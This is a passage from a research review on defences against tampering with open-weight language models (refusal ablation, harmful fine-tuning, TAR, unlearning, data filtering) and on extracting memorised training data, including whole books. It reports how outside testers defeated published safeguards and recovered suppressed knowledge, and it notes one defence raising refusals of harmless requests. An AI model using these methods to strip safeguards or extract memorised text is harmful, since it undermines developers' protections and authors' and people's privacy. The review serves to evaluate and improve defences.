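ART made ablation much less successful but did nothing against fine-tuning. SEAM had little effect on either attack here. TAR helped against both, though much more against fine-tuning, so the two kinds of resistance can overlap. The 83% for ablation against TAR is far above the 26% in the first table, although both tests used BeaverTails. The tests used different judges, which may explain some of the difference and makes comparisons between the two tables unreliable.

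Combining TAR and ART gave the best protection against fine-tuning and nearly the best against ablation, but both attacks still succeeded often. ART can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A small Gemma model refused none of them before ART and 11% afterwards.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A base model has no refusal training to remove, so its safety gap is close to zero however much dangerous knowledge it has. A model with strong refusals and no dangerous knowledge would also have a small gap. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the model's capability without safeguards. TamperBench found that compliance training can still make a base model more useful to an attacker. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) designed the toolkit in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* for chat models, and they say it might need adapting for base models.

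Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals, which has the same effect as training it to comply with harmful requests, even if the developer didn't intend this. The toolkit includes sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless examples to test for this, since a well-meaning developer might publish the weakened model, which others could then misuse. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for ordinary science or security work can also give it dangerous capabilities as a side effect. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights, a case outside the threat model that OpenAI asked METR to review.

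The hidden-capability argument assumes that the model learned the dangerous knowledge in training. If the training data lacked that knowledge, removing refusal leaves a model that complies but can't supply it. In practice, a model may lack only some of the knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. After compliance training, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Halving a dataset can leave most of its facts in place, so this result provides little evidence about stricter filtering like that attempted in *Deep Ignorance*.

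If a compliant model answers badly because of a clumsy jailbreak, an attacker can switch to ablation or better fine-tuning. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker needs capability training. Developers could also make the answers bad on purpose. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that uses decoys to make a model's harmful answers false once someone has removed its refusals. Before applying it to any model, the researchers checked that the undefended version gave sufficiently accurate harmful answers after the same attack, so that they would not credit the defence with errors the model would have made anyway.

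## Attempts to make safeguards survive modification

No safeguard can survive every change to a model's weights, because a person with enough data and computing power can retrain any model to do anything that a model of its size can learn. Researchers therefore aim to make removing a safeguard take a lot of data and computing power, ideally as much as training a new model.

### What counts as durable

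Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it or if doing so is significantly harder than usual. They compare this to safe ratings. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time.

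For language models, researchers usually measure the time in fine-tuning steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the recovery time of an attack $A$ as

$$\tau_A = \min\{t : L(\theta_t) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights after $t$ steps of the attack, $L$ is the loss on the task the developer wants to block, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss at which the attack counts as a success. The recovery time depends on the attacker's data, settings and luck as well as on the model. A claim about all attackers must therefore hold for the fastest attack available to them, which is hard to find.

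A durable safeguard also has to leave the model useful. A model with random weights would resist tampering very well, but it couldn't perform any useful task.

### Training against simulated attacks

One approach is to attack the model during training and adjust its weights until the attacks stop working. The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used it mainly to suppress hazardous knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model.

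1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this was a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text.
2. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back.
3. In the outer loop, the developer calculates which change in the attacked copy's weights would make it worse at hazardous text, and applies that change to the original model.
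4. The same update includes a correction that keeps the original model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

The researchers repeated the last three steps 750 times with varying attacks. The procedure searches for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{resist}}(A(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

$A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $A$, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over the simulated attacks. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low if the original model is still useful, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight influences all 64 steps of the attack, so TAR approximates this by treating the attack's total effect as a fixed shift in the weights.

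The choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly recovered. Rewarding predictions that stayed spread out over many tokens worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacks at every step.

They then tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method. It shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, and, in the last column, on questions about other subjects.

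| Subject | No defence | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | Other subjects, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU lost most of its effect under attack, while TAR held up well on average. However, TAR lowered scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model.

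### What happened when others tested TAR

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the public TAR biosecurity model, using the original code. According to the TAR paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. The published results were within the range they observed, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

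An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence that usually works may offer little protection. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, five independent runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one success.

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In biosecurity, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, so a high average across them was a misleading guide to the worst case. The original tests also showed that fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the safeguard. The current version of the paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

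Qi and colleagues also investigated why some attacks failed. In the first few steps the gradients were very large and the loss rose sharply, probably because the updates damaged the model. When they made the early steps gentler, the loss fell smoothly and the attack consistently recovered most of the knowledge. So the finished model still seems to have depended on early instability to resist attacks, a weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove by changing the loss.

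TamperBench later found that TAR gave limited protection and caused a large loss of general knowledge. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) strengthens the attacks simulated during training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences weaken as an attacker keeps training the model.

### Changing how the model represents harm

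Other defences try to disrupt the internal processing that harmful answers depend on. Circuit breakers train LoRA adapters at several layers to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and make them perpendicular to the original ones on harmful text. For example, if a harmful request originally produced the activation $(2,1)$, the training might move it to $(-1,2)$, which is perpendicular because $2\times(-1)+1\times2=0$. Later layers then no longer receive the pattern they would have used to continue the answer.

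Circuit breakers work well against some attacks that leave the weights alone, but fine-tuning can easily restore the old processing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned models with circuit breakers on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the suppressed biology knowledge quickly came back. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether circuit breakers could preserve refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, more often than against the ordinary chat model.

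A related method, RepNoise, pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers reported that a small Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times, the most harmful of the resulting models was nearly as harmful as an undefended model at two of the three learning rates tested. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also largely undid the defence.

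Some newer defences are designed to withstand directional ablation. Extended-refusal training teaches the model longer refusals to spread the signal to refuse over many tokens. Another method trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. An attacker who later removes the same direction will presumably leave this other mechanism intact.

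Young reviewed the results of these methods. With extended refusals, ablation lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. Training against ablation reduced the attack's success rate from 53% to 10% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a version that removed the refusal direction at random reduced the success rate by about 95%. Another defence, which plants decoy directions to mislead an attacker who compares average activations, cut the success rate of one automated attack from 88.7% to 18%.

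These figures come from the research that proposed the defences, and an attacker who knows about a defence can change methods. Decoys may be useless against edits that don't depend on finding a direction. The training may also do less than it appears to. In one 7-billion-parameter model, adversarial safety training moved the representation of refusal to an earlier layer but didn't spread it over more dimensions. An attacker can also switch to fine-tuning, though Kuo and colleagues found that combining TAR with their own training against ablation made both ablation and fine-tuning attacks less successful.

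### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after pre-training, so that an attacker has nothing to recover. A typical method trains the model to do badly on a "forget" set of hazardous text and well on a "retain" set of harmless text. RMU and the first stage of TAR do this by pushing activations on the forget set towards random vectors.

A model that does poorly on a test may still have the knowledge being tested. As a better check, Qi and colleagues propose training the model on text that doesn't contain that knowledge, which shouldn't bring it back if it is really gone. They fine-tuned the TAR biosecurity model on its own retain set, which doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered.

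Even without tampering, the first public version of that model scored above 45% on the WMDP biology questions when they came in its usual chat format and a person or another model read its full answers. It scored about 25% in the standard test format. Its developers fixed this in the next version, which then became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Other methods have the same problem as TAR. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning hides hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the more ambitious goal of stopping a released model from acquiring a chosen capability through later training.

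Even completely removing hazardous knowledge from a model wouldn't guarantee that it relearns that knowledge slowly. Rosati and colleagues prove this with a tiny model that outputs $ax$, where $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is $x$. Suppose the developer releases it with $a=0$. It always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. But the loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, and its gradient at $a=0$ is −1, so a single training step of size 1 sets $a=1$ and makes every answer correct. A language model that knows a lot of ordinary biology might similarly need little training to learn the hazardous parts.

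### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on hazardous biology and some without.

The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from about 24,000 specialist documents. Documents with two or more of these terms go to a small classifier, which judges whether the content is hazardous, and the rest stay in the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. This must have removed a lot of harmless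 science too, although the model did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used versions of the WMDP biology test designed to prevent guessing. In the standard version, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. In one of their versions, the researchers showed the model each answer separately and calculated the probability it assigned to each. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version.

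The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, whereas it restores such knowledge in unlearned models.

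A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

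It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A person who can find the right paper can also read it, so a model that repeats it adds little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical information better than novices, and that a knowledgeable model may likewise search better than an ignorant one. They know of no direct test of this possibility in large models.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested whether training on false information about hazardous biology would make the knowledge even harder to restore. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The paper suggests that even false text may have made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

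### Does the filtering result hold up?

Rosati and colleagues argue that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* may come from how the weights happen to be scaled. In a model whose output is $u \times v$, the weights $u=v=1$ and the weights $u=10$, $v=0.1$ both give an output of 1. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second model therefore learns about 50 times as fast, even though the two behave identically on release. Language models contain pairs of weight matrices that can be rescaled in the same way, without any data or training.

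The researchers fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, although three runs are too few to be sure of a difference that size. The experiment was also far shorter than the 10,000-step attack, and the calculation behind it holds exactly only for the simplest training rule. Rosati and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. Their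 experiment is good support for a more cautious claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that filtering can still be useful but removing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery.

Casper and colleagues count OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss as ineffective, which is another reason for caution. But OpenAI only halved several biology datasets, while the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded any document with two suspect terms. Model size could also matter, since a larger model may learn more from whatever the filter misses. Casper and colleagues say developers publish too little about their filters for precise comparisons.

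Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for some narrower scientific topics or for simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers trained models on data without toxic text and found that some were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* reports that when one family of such models was attacked with fine-tuning, the filtered versions weren't consistently more resistant.

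They suggest that filtering works for precise facts because these appear in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most traces of them. Rudeness and obedience don't depend on such facts, and a model can learn them from almost any text. It may even need some examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to avoid. Hacking is a difficult case because attack and defence require much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

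### Steps, examples and dollars

Casper and colleagues write that researchers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas outside testers have found that the best methods last for only several hundred steps. (Casper and O'Brien are also the lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*.) Part of this gap comes from the different units. A step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each cover 9,600 examples. But TAR's original claim of resistance to 5,000 steps was already measured in steps, and outside testers broke it with shorter attacks.

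Most tests also cover only one kind of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is incomplete because people running a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues showed the same weakness by using directional ablation against defences designed to resist fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that nobody has studied model merging, quantisation and several other changes as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

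A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker can still be worthwhile. Qi and colleagues note that it might prevent a well-meaning developer from weakening a model by accident, but that its makers should then claim only that much.

The number of training steps an attack needs may be a poor measure of how well a safeguard resists deliberate attackers. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. Good data may be harder to get than computing time. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and producing truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This difficulty is the best argument for filtering over unlearning, because an attacker can often restore an unlearned model's knowledge with harmless text but has to find another source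 for the knowledge missing from a well-filtered model.

It is uncertain how long tamper-resistant safeguards will remain an obstacle to attackers. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that attackers can increasingly use other AI models to help with the engineering needed to get around a safeguard. If so, the same number of steps would take less skill and effort each year.

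## Memorised training data and how much can be extracted

Most of the training text that remains after filtering leaves only general patterns in a model's weights, but the weights also store some passages almost word for word, and everyone who downloads the model gets those passages too. This matters to authors whose books were in the data, to people whose personal details were on a scraped web page, and to developers who treat their training data as a trade secret.

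### What counts as memorised

A model has memorised a text if its weights store information specific to that text, so the model assigns it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the text, and researchers test for it in two ways.

The easier test, called discoverable extraction, uses the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain a $k$-token string $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model outputs exactly $s$ when given $p$, choosing its most likely token at every step. This test measures what a model would reveal to someone who already has the beginning of the text.

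*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a training text as extractably memorised if someone without access to the training set can write a prompt that makes the model output it.

Membership inference is a separate task in which the tester already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can be yes even if the model would never output the text.

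A software licence copied across thousands of websites may appear in response to many different prompts, so it passes every test for memorisation. A paragraph from the middle of a novel may appear only if the prompt is the paragraph before it, which an outsider doesn't have. A blog post that occurred once in the data may never appear, but the model may still give it a slightly higher probability than a similar post written after training, which suggests that the blog post was in the training set.

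The two tests also give different results in practice. GPT-Neo 6B, an early open model, reproduced 5,010 passages in one test set when given their true beginnings (the discoverable test). Only about 36% of these also appeared when Nasr and colleagues sampled several hundred billion tokens without using the training data to write the prompts. Another 618 passages appeared in the samples but had failed the discoverable test, probably because it checks only the most likely continuation.

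### Calculating the probability of a passage

As with harmful answers, the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that a model, given the preceding text, writes exactly the next 50 tokens of a training text. If every token has a probability of 0.98, $q$ is about 0.36, but if every token has a probability of 0.90, $q$ is only about 0.005. Long exact matches are strong evidence of memorisation because even a model that is very good at predicting the next token can have almost no chance of reproducing a long passage exactly.

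As with jailbreaks, repeated tries raise the chance of success. If each try has probability $q$ of producing the passage, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 0.001, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes about $3/q$ tries, or 3,000 here.

Someone with the weights can calculate $q$ exactly, however small it is, by running the prompt and the true continuation through the model once. A tester who only sees a closed model's output has to estimate $q$ by sampling, and if $q$ is one in a billion, they will almost certainly never see the true continuation.

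### A billion tokens from each model

Before 2023, the best-known extraction test had found about 600 memorised passages in OpenAI's GPT-2. Researchers had checked the candidates by hand with web searches, so nobody could tell how many memorised passages in the model's output they had missed.

Nasr and colleagues automated the check by prompting each model with short random snippets of Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens. They then searched the output for runs of at least 50 tokens that occurred word for word in a reference collection. For nine fully open models, the reference was the model's own training data. For models whose developers had published only the weights, the researchers combined four public datasets into 9 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. The evaluation took three weeks on one large machine.

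The 50-token threshold was based on a search for overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so the threshold was set at twice that length. Repetitive strings, such as lists of numbers, were also excluded.

The table gives results for six of the models with undisclosed training data. The last column estimates how many different matches each model would produce if sampling continued much longer.

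| Model | Share of output copied | Unique 50-token matches | Estimated minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.294% | 627,719 | 3.3 million |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 | 16.7 million |
| Mistral 7B | 0.515% | 1,322,674 | 7.7 million |
| Falcon 7B | 0.069% | 101,585 | 0.6 million |
| Falcon 40B | 0.122% | 199,520 | 1.3 million |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.094% | 108,787 | 0.6 million |

The paper's text suggests that Mistral 7B may memorise much less than Falcon 7B, but this table has 13 times as many matches for Mistral. The table is probably right, since Mistral is well ahead in all three columns, and the text seems to swap the two names.

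The matches overlap, so there are more of them than separate copied passages. For example, a copied run of 60 tokens contains 11 different 50-token sequences. About 2.9 million of the billion tokens LLaMA 7B generated were copied, enough for at most 59,000 non-overlapping sequences of that length.

In other ways the figures are too low, because the reference collection can't contain everything the models were trained on and a billion tokens is a small sample. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text with GPT-Neo 6B, they found more than 30 million unique matches, nearly ten times what the estimate from a billion tokens had predicted. They calculate that this model can output almost a gigabyte of its training data, equivalent to about 10% of its capacity.

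Early results can also be misleading about which model has memorised more. Pythia 1.4B at first produced new matches faster than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but it began repeating itself sooner and produced fewer in total.

Nasr and colleagues also tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). With ordinary prompts, it seemed safer than any of the open models, and only 0.02% of its output was copied. They then found a kind of prompt that made it drop its conversational behaviour and write more like a base model. With $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. They informed OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried.

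They then took the 1,000 longest passages and prompted the same model with the true beginning of each. It continued only 3.5% of them correctly, although it had already output every one. A related OpenAI model with no conversational training continued 75%. Chat training had evidently hidden the memorised text without removing it, much as refusal training hides dangerous knowledge. This makes it hard to tell from a chat model's ordinary replies how much it has memorised. With open weights, a tester can often examine the base model instead, or leave out the chat format, and anyone who wants to extract the text can do the same.

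### Size, repetition and longer training

Carlini and colleagues studied what makes a model memorise more of its training data. They tested four GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They took about 500,000 passages from the Pile, deliberately including many that occurred repeatedly, and counted how often each model continued a passage exactly for 50 tokens.

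Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had not been trained on the Pile. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed 6%. Larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, and the passages they got right were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. So most of the difference came from memorisation. The 40% figure is a poor estimate for the Pile as a whole, because the sample contained so much repeated text. The researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

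Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900. Longer prompts also increased the share. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% when given 450. Any extraction rate therefore depends on how much of the original the tester supplies.

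Longer training also seems to increase memorisation. Developers often train a small model beyond the point that makes best use of training compute, because it then costs less to run than a larger model of similar quality. Meta did this with LLaMA but gave its older OPT family comparatively little training. LLaMA 7B produced almost six times as many matches as OPT 6.7B. The two families differ in other ways, so better evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues' tests of models trained for different numbers of passes over the same data. Models trained for more passes had more extractable text. Since the supply of good text is limited, longer training often means more passes.

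Removing duplicates from the training data, which should reduce memorisation, helped very little in the Pythia models. The 6.9-billion-parameter version trained on deduplicated data produced 1,313,758 unique matches, slightly more than the 1,281,172 from the ordinary version. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the deduplication was too coarse. Another likely reason is that both versions had the same number of training steps, so the deduplicated version went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times instead of once. The extra repetition may have cancelled some of the benefit.

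Most of these tests use one model and one prompt per passage. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) studies an attacker who can combine several models and prompts. Larger models and longer prompts extract more on average, but some passages were extracted only with a smaller model, a shorter prompt or a copy saved earlier in training. Counting a passage as extracted if any attempt succeeded raised the total by up to a factor of two, and the gain persisted in models trained on deduplicated data. Developers of open-weight models commonly publish several sizes and versions, and they can't withdraw the old ones.

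### Whole books in Llama 3.1

A low average can hide a few texts that a model has memorised almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore measured books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). In the latest version, they tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

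They moved through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they took 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability $q$ that the model would generate the next 50. They counted a continuation as extracted if $q$ was at least 0.1%. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised the most, but even its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, and it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample of Books3. However, it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. The table shows how coverage depends on the model, the book and the minimum value of $q$. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against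 Meta.

| Book and model | $q$ at least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| *Harry Potter*, LLaMA 1 65B | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |

Coverage of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 96% at the study's cutoff of 0.1%. Models of similar size from other developers had memorised much less of the same books. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in an early DeepSeek model. Among Meta's models of the same size, newer ones generally memorised more than older ones.

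Short prompts may miss much of what a model has memorised. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For some other books, coverage stopped rising well short of the whole text.

The widely quoted figure of 42% comes from the first version of this study, which covered 36 books. It is the share of the first Harry Potter book that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well enough to reproduce in 50-token excerpts at least half the time, as Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* explains. In the latest version, the equivalent figure is 43.26%. For $q$ to reach 50%, the 50 tokens need an average probability of about 98.6% each, so the 0.98 in the earlier example would be too low.

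The tester has to supply the preceding 50 tokens every time, which takes a copy of the book, so the 42% doesn't mean that the model will write out that much of the book on request. The figure also understates how much of the book is in the weights, since lowering the required probability to 1% raises the total to about 91%.

In this one case, though, Cooper and colleagues recovered a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the opening chapter, searched for high-probability continuations, and kept feeding the model its own output. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading each time, but they supplied no more of the story. They chose the most thoroughly memorised book they had and don't expect the same result for most others.

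Nobody outside Meta knows why the model memorised this book so well. According to Understanding AI, Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as LLaMA 1 65B, and may have trained it on Books3 more than once. Quotations on fan sites could also have contributed. But Mark Lemley, a law professor and one of the study's lead researchers, says that quotations would tend to come from a few favourite passages, while the memorised text is spread over the entire book.

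### Matches that aren't exact

All these figures count only exact copies, so even a stray space prevents a match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts continuations that differ from the original by up to five token edits. There are too many possible variants to check them all, so the method searches for the most probable ones and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound because the search can miss some variants.

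The researchers tested the fully open OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. They extracted 0.61% of the passages when they took only the most likely continuation and required an exact match. The rate rose to 1.42% when they counted every exact match with a probability of at least 0.1%, and to 2.57% when they also allowed small differences. It stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so the extra matches weren't just lucky guesses.

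Counting only exact matches misses more memorised text in larger models. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small differences added 76 extractable passages in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The differences were typically in spelling, punctuation or the spacing around a dash, so a reader or a court would be unlikely to treat such a passage as a new text.

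### Predictable or memorised?

A model can also reproduce text it was never trained on, if the text is predictable enough. Almost any capable model will correctly finish a well-known list or a routine phrase. A test that uses only training data can't distinguish such predictions from memorisation, and some researchers have argued that extraction is therefore unreliable evidence of memorisation.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues address the objection in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, published in July 2026. They begin with a deliberately flawed test, giving a chat model a passage and asking it to repeat the passage word for word. The model succeeded on 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never been trained on, so the first figure alone would have wrongly suggested massive extraction.

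They found the same problem in a serious method from 2024, which counts a text as memorised if an automated search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Under a slightly modified version of that test, Llama 2 13B counted as having memorised both a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this test doesn't show that it did.

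Their answer is a matched comparison. The tester collects texts that are as similar as possible to the training texts but can't have been in the training data, usually because people wrote them later. These are the controls. The tester then runs exactly the same procedure on both groups and treats a text as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than the controls can account for. For a single text, with $N$ controls of which $m$ score at least as high, the calculation is

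$$\hat p = \frac{1+m}{N+1}$$

A small $\hat p$ means that hardly any unmemorised text scores as high. If none of 5,000 controls does, $\hat p$ is about 0.02%.

Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. When the model had to reproduce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, calculated from the controls, was 1.84%. About 24% of the apparent extractions could therefore have come from ordinary prediction, though the comparison can't identify which ones.

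With 50-token continuations, the model correctly reproduced the text for 0.74% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 0.04%. That false-positive rate came from a single control passage, whose text turned out to have been in the training data. This makes the other results in this section more credible, since they mostly rely on 50-token matches, but it casts doubt on studies that count much shorter ones.

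The comparison also shows that longer continuations reveal more memorisation, not less. The researchers repeated the test using exact probabilities and set the cutoff so that only about 0.1% of the controls would pass. After subtracting that error rate, they found memorisation in 1.06% of the passages with 10-token continuations and 2.64% with 50-token ones. A model can easily get ten predictable words right without having memorised them, so a short continuation needs a probability near 1 to stand out from the controls.

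The method depends on good controls, which can be hard to find. Later texts often quote earlier ones, and some texts have no later equivalent. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. A text that fails the test may still be in the weights, since another prompt might have revealed it.

### Memorised but out of reach

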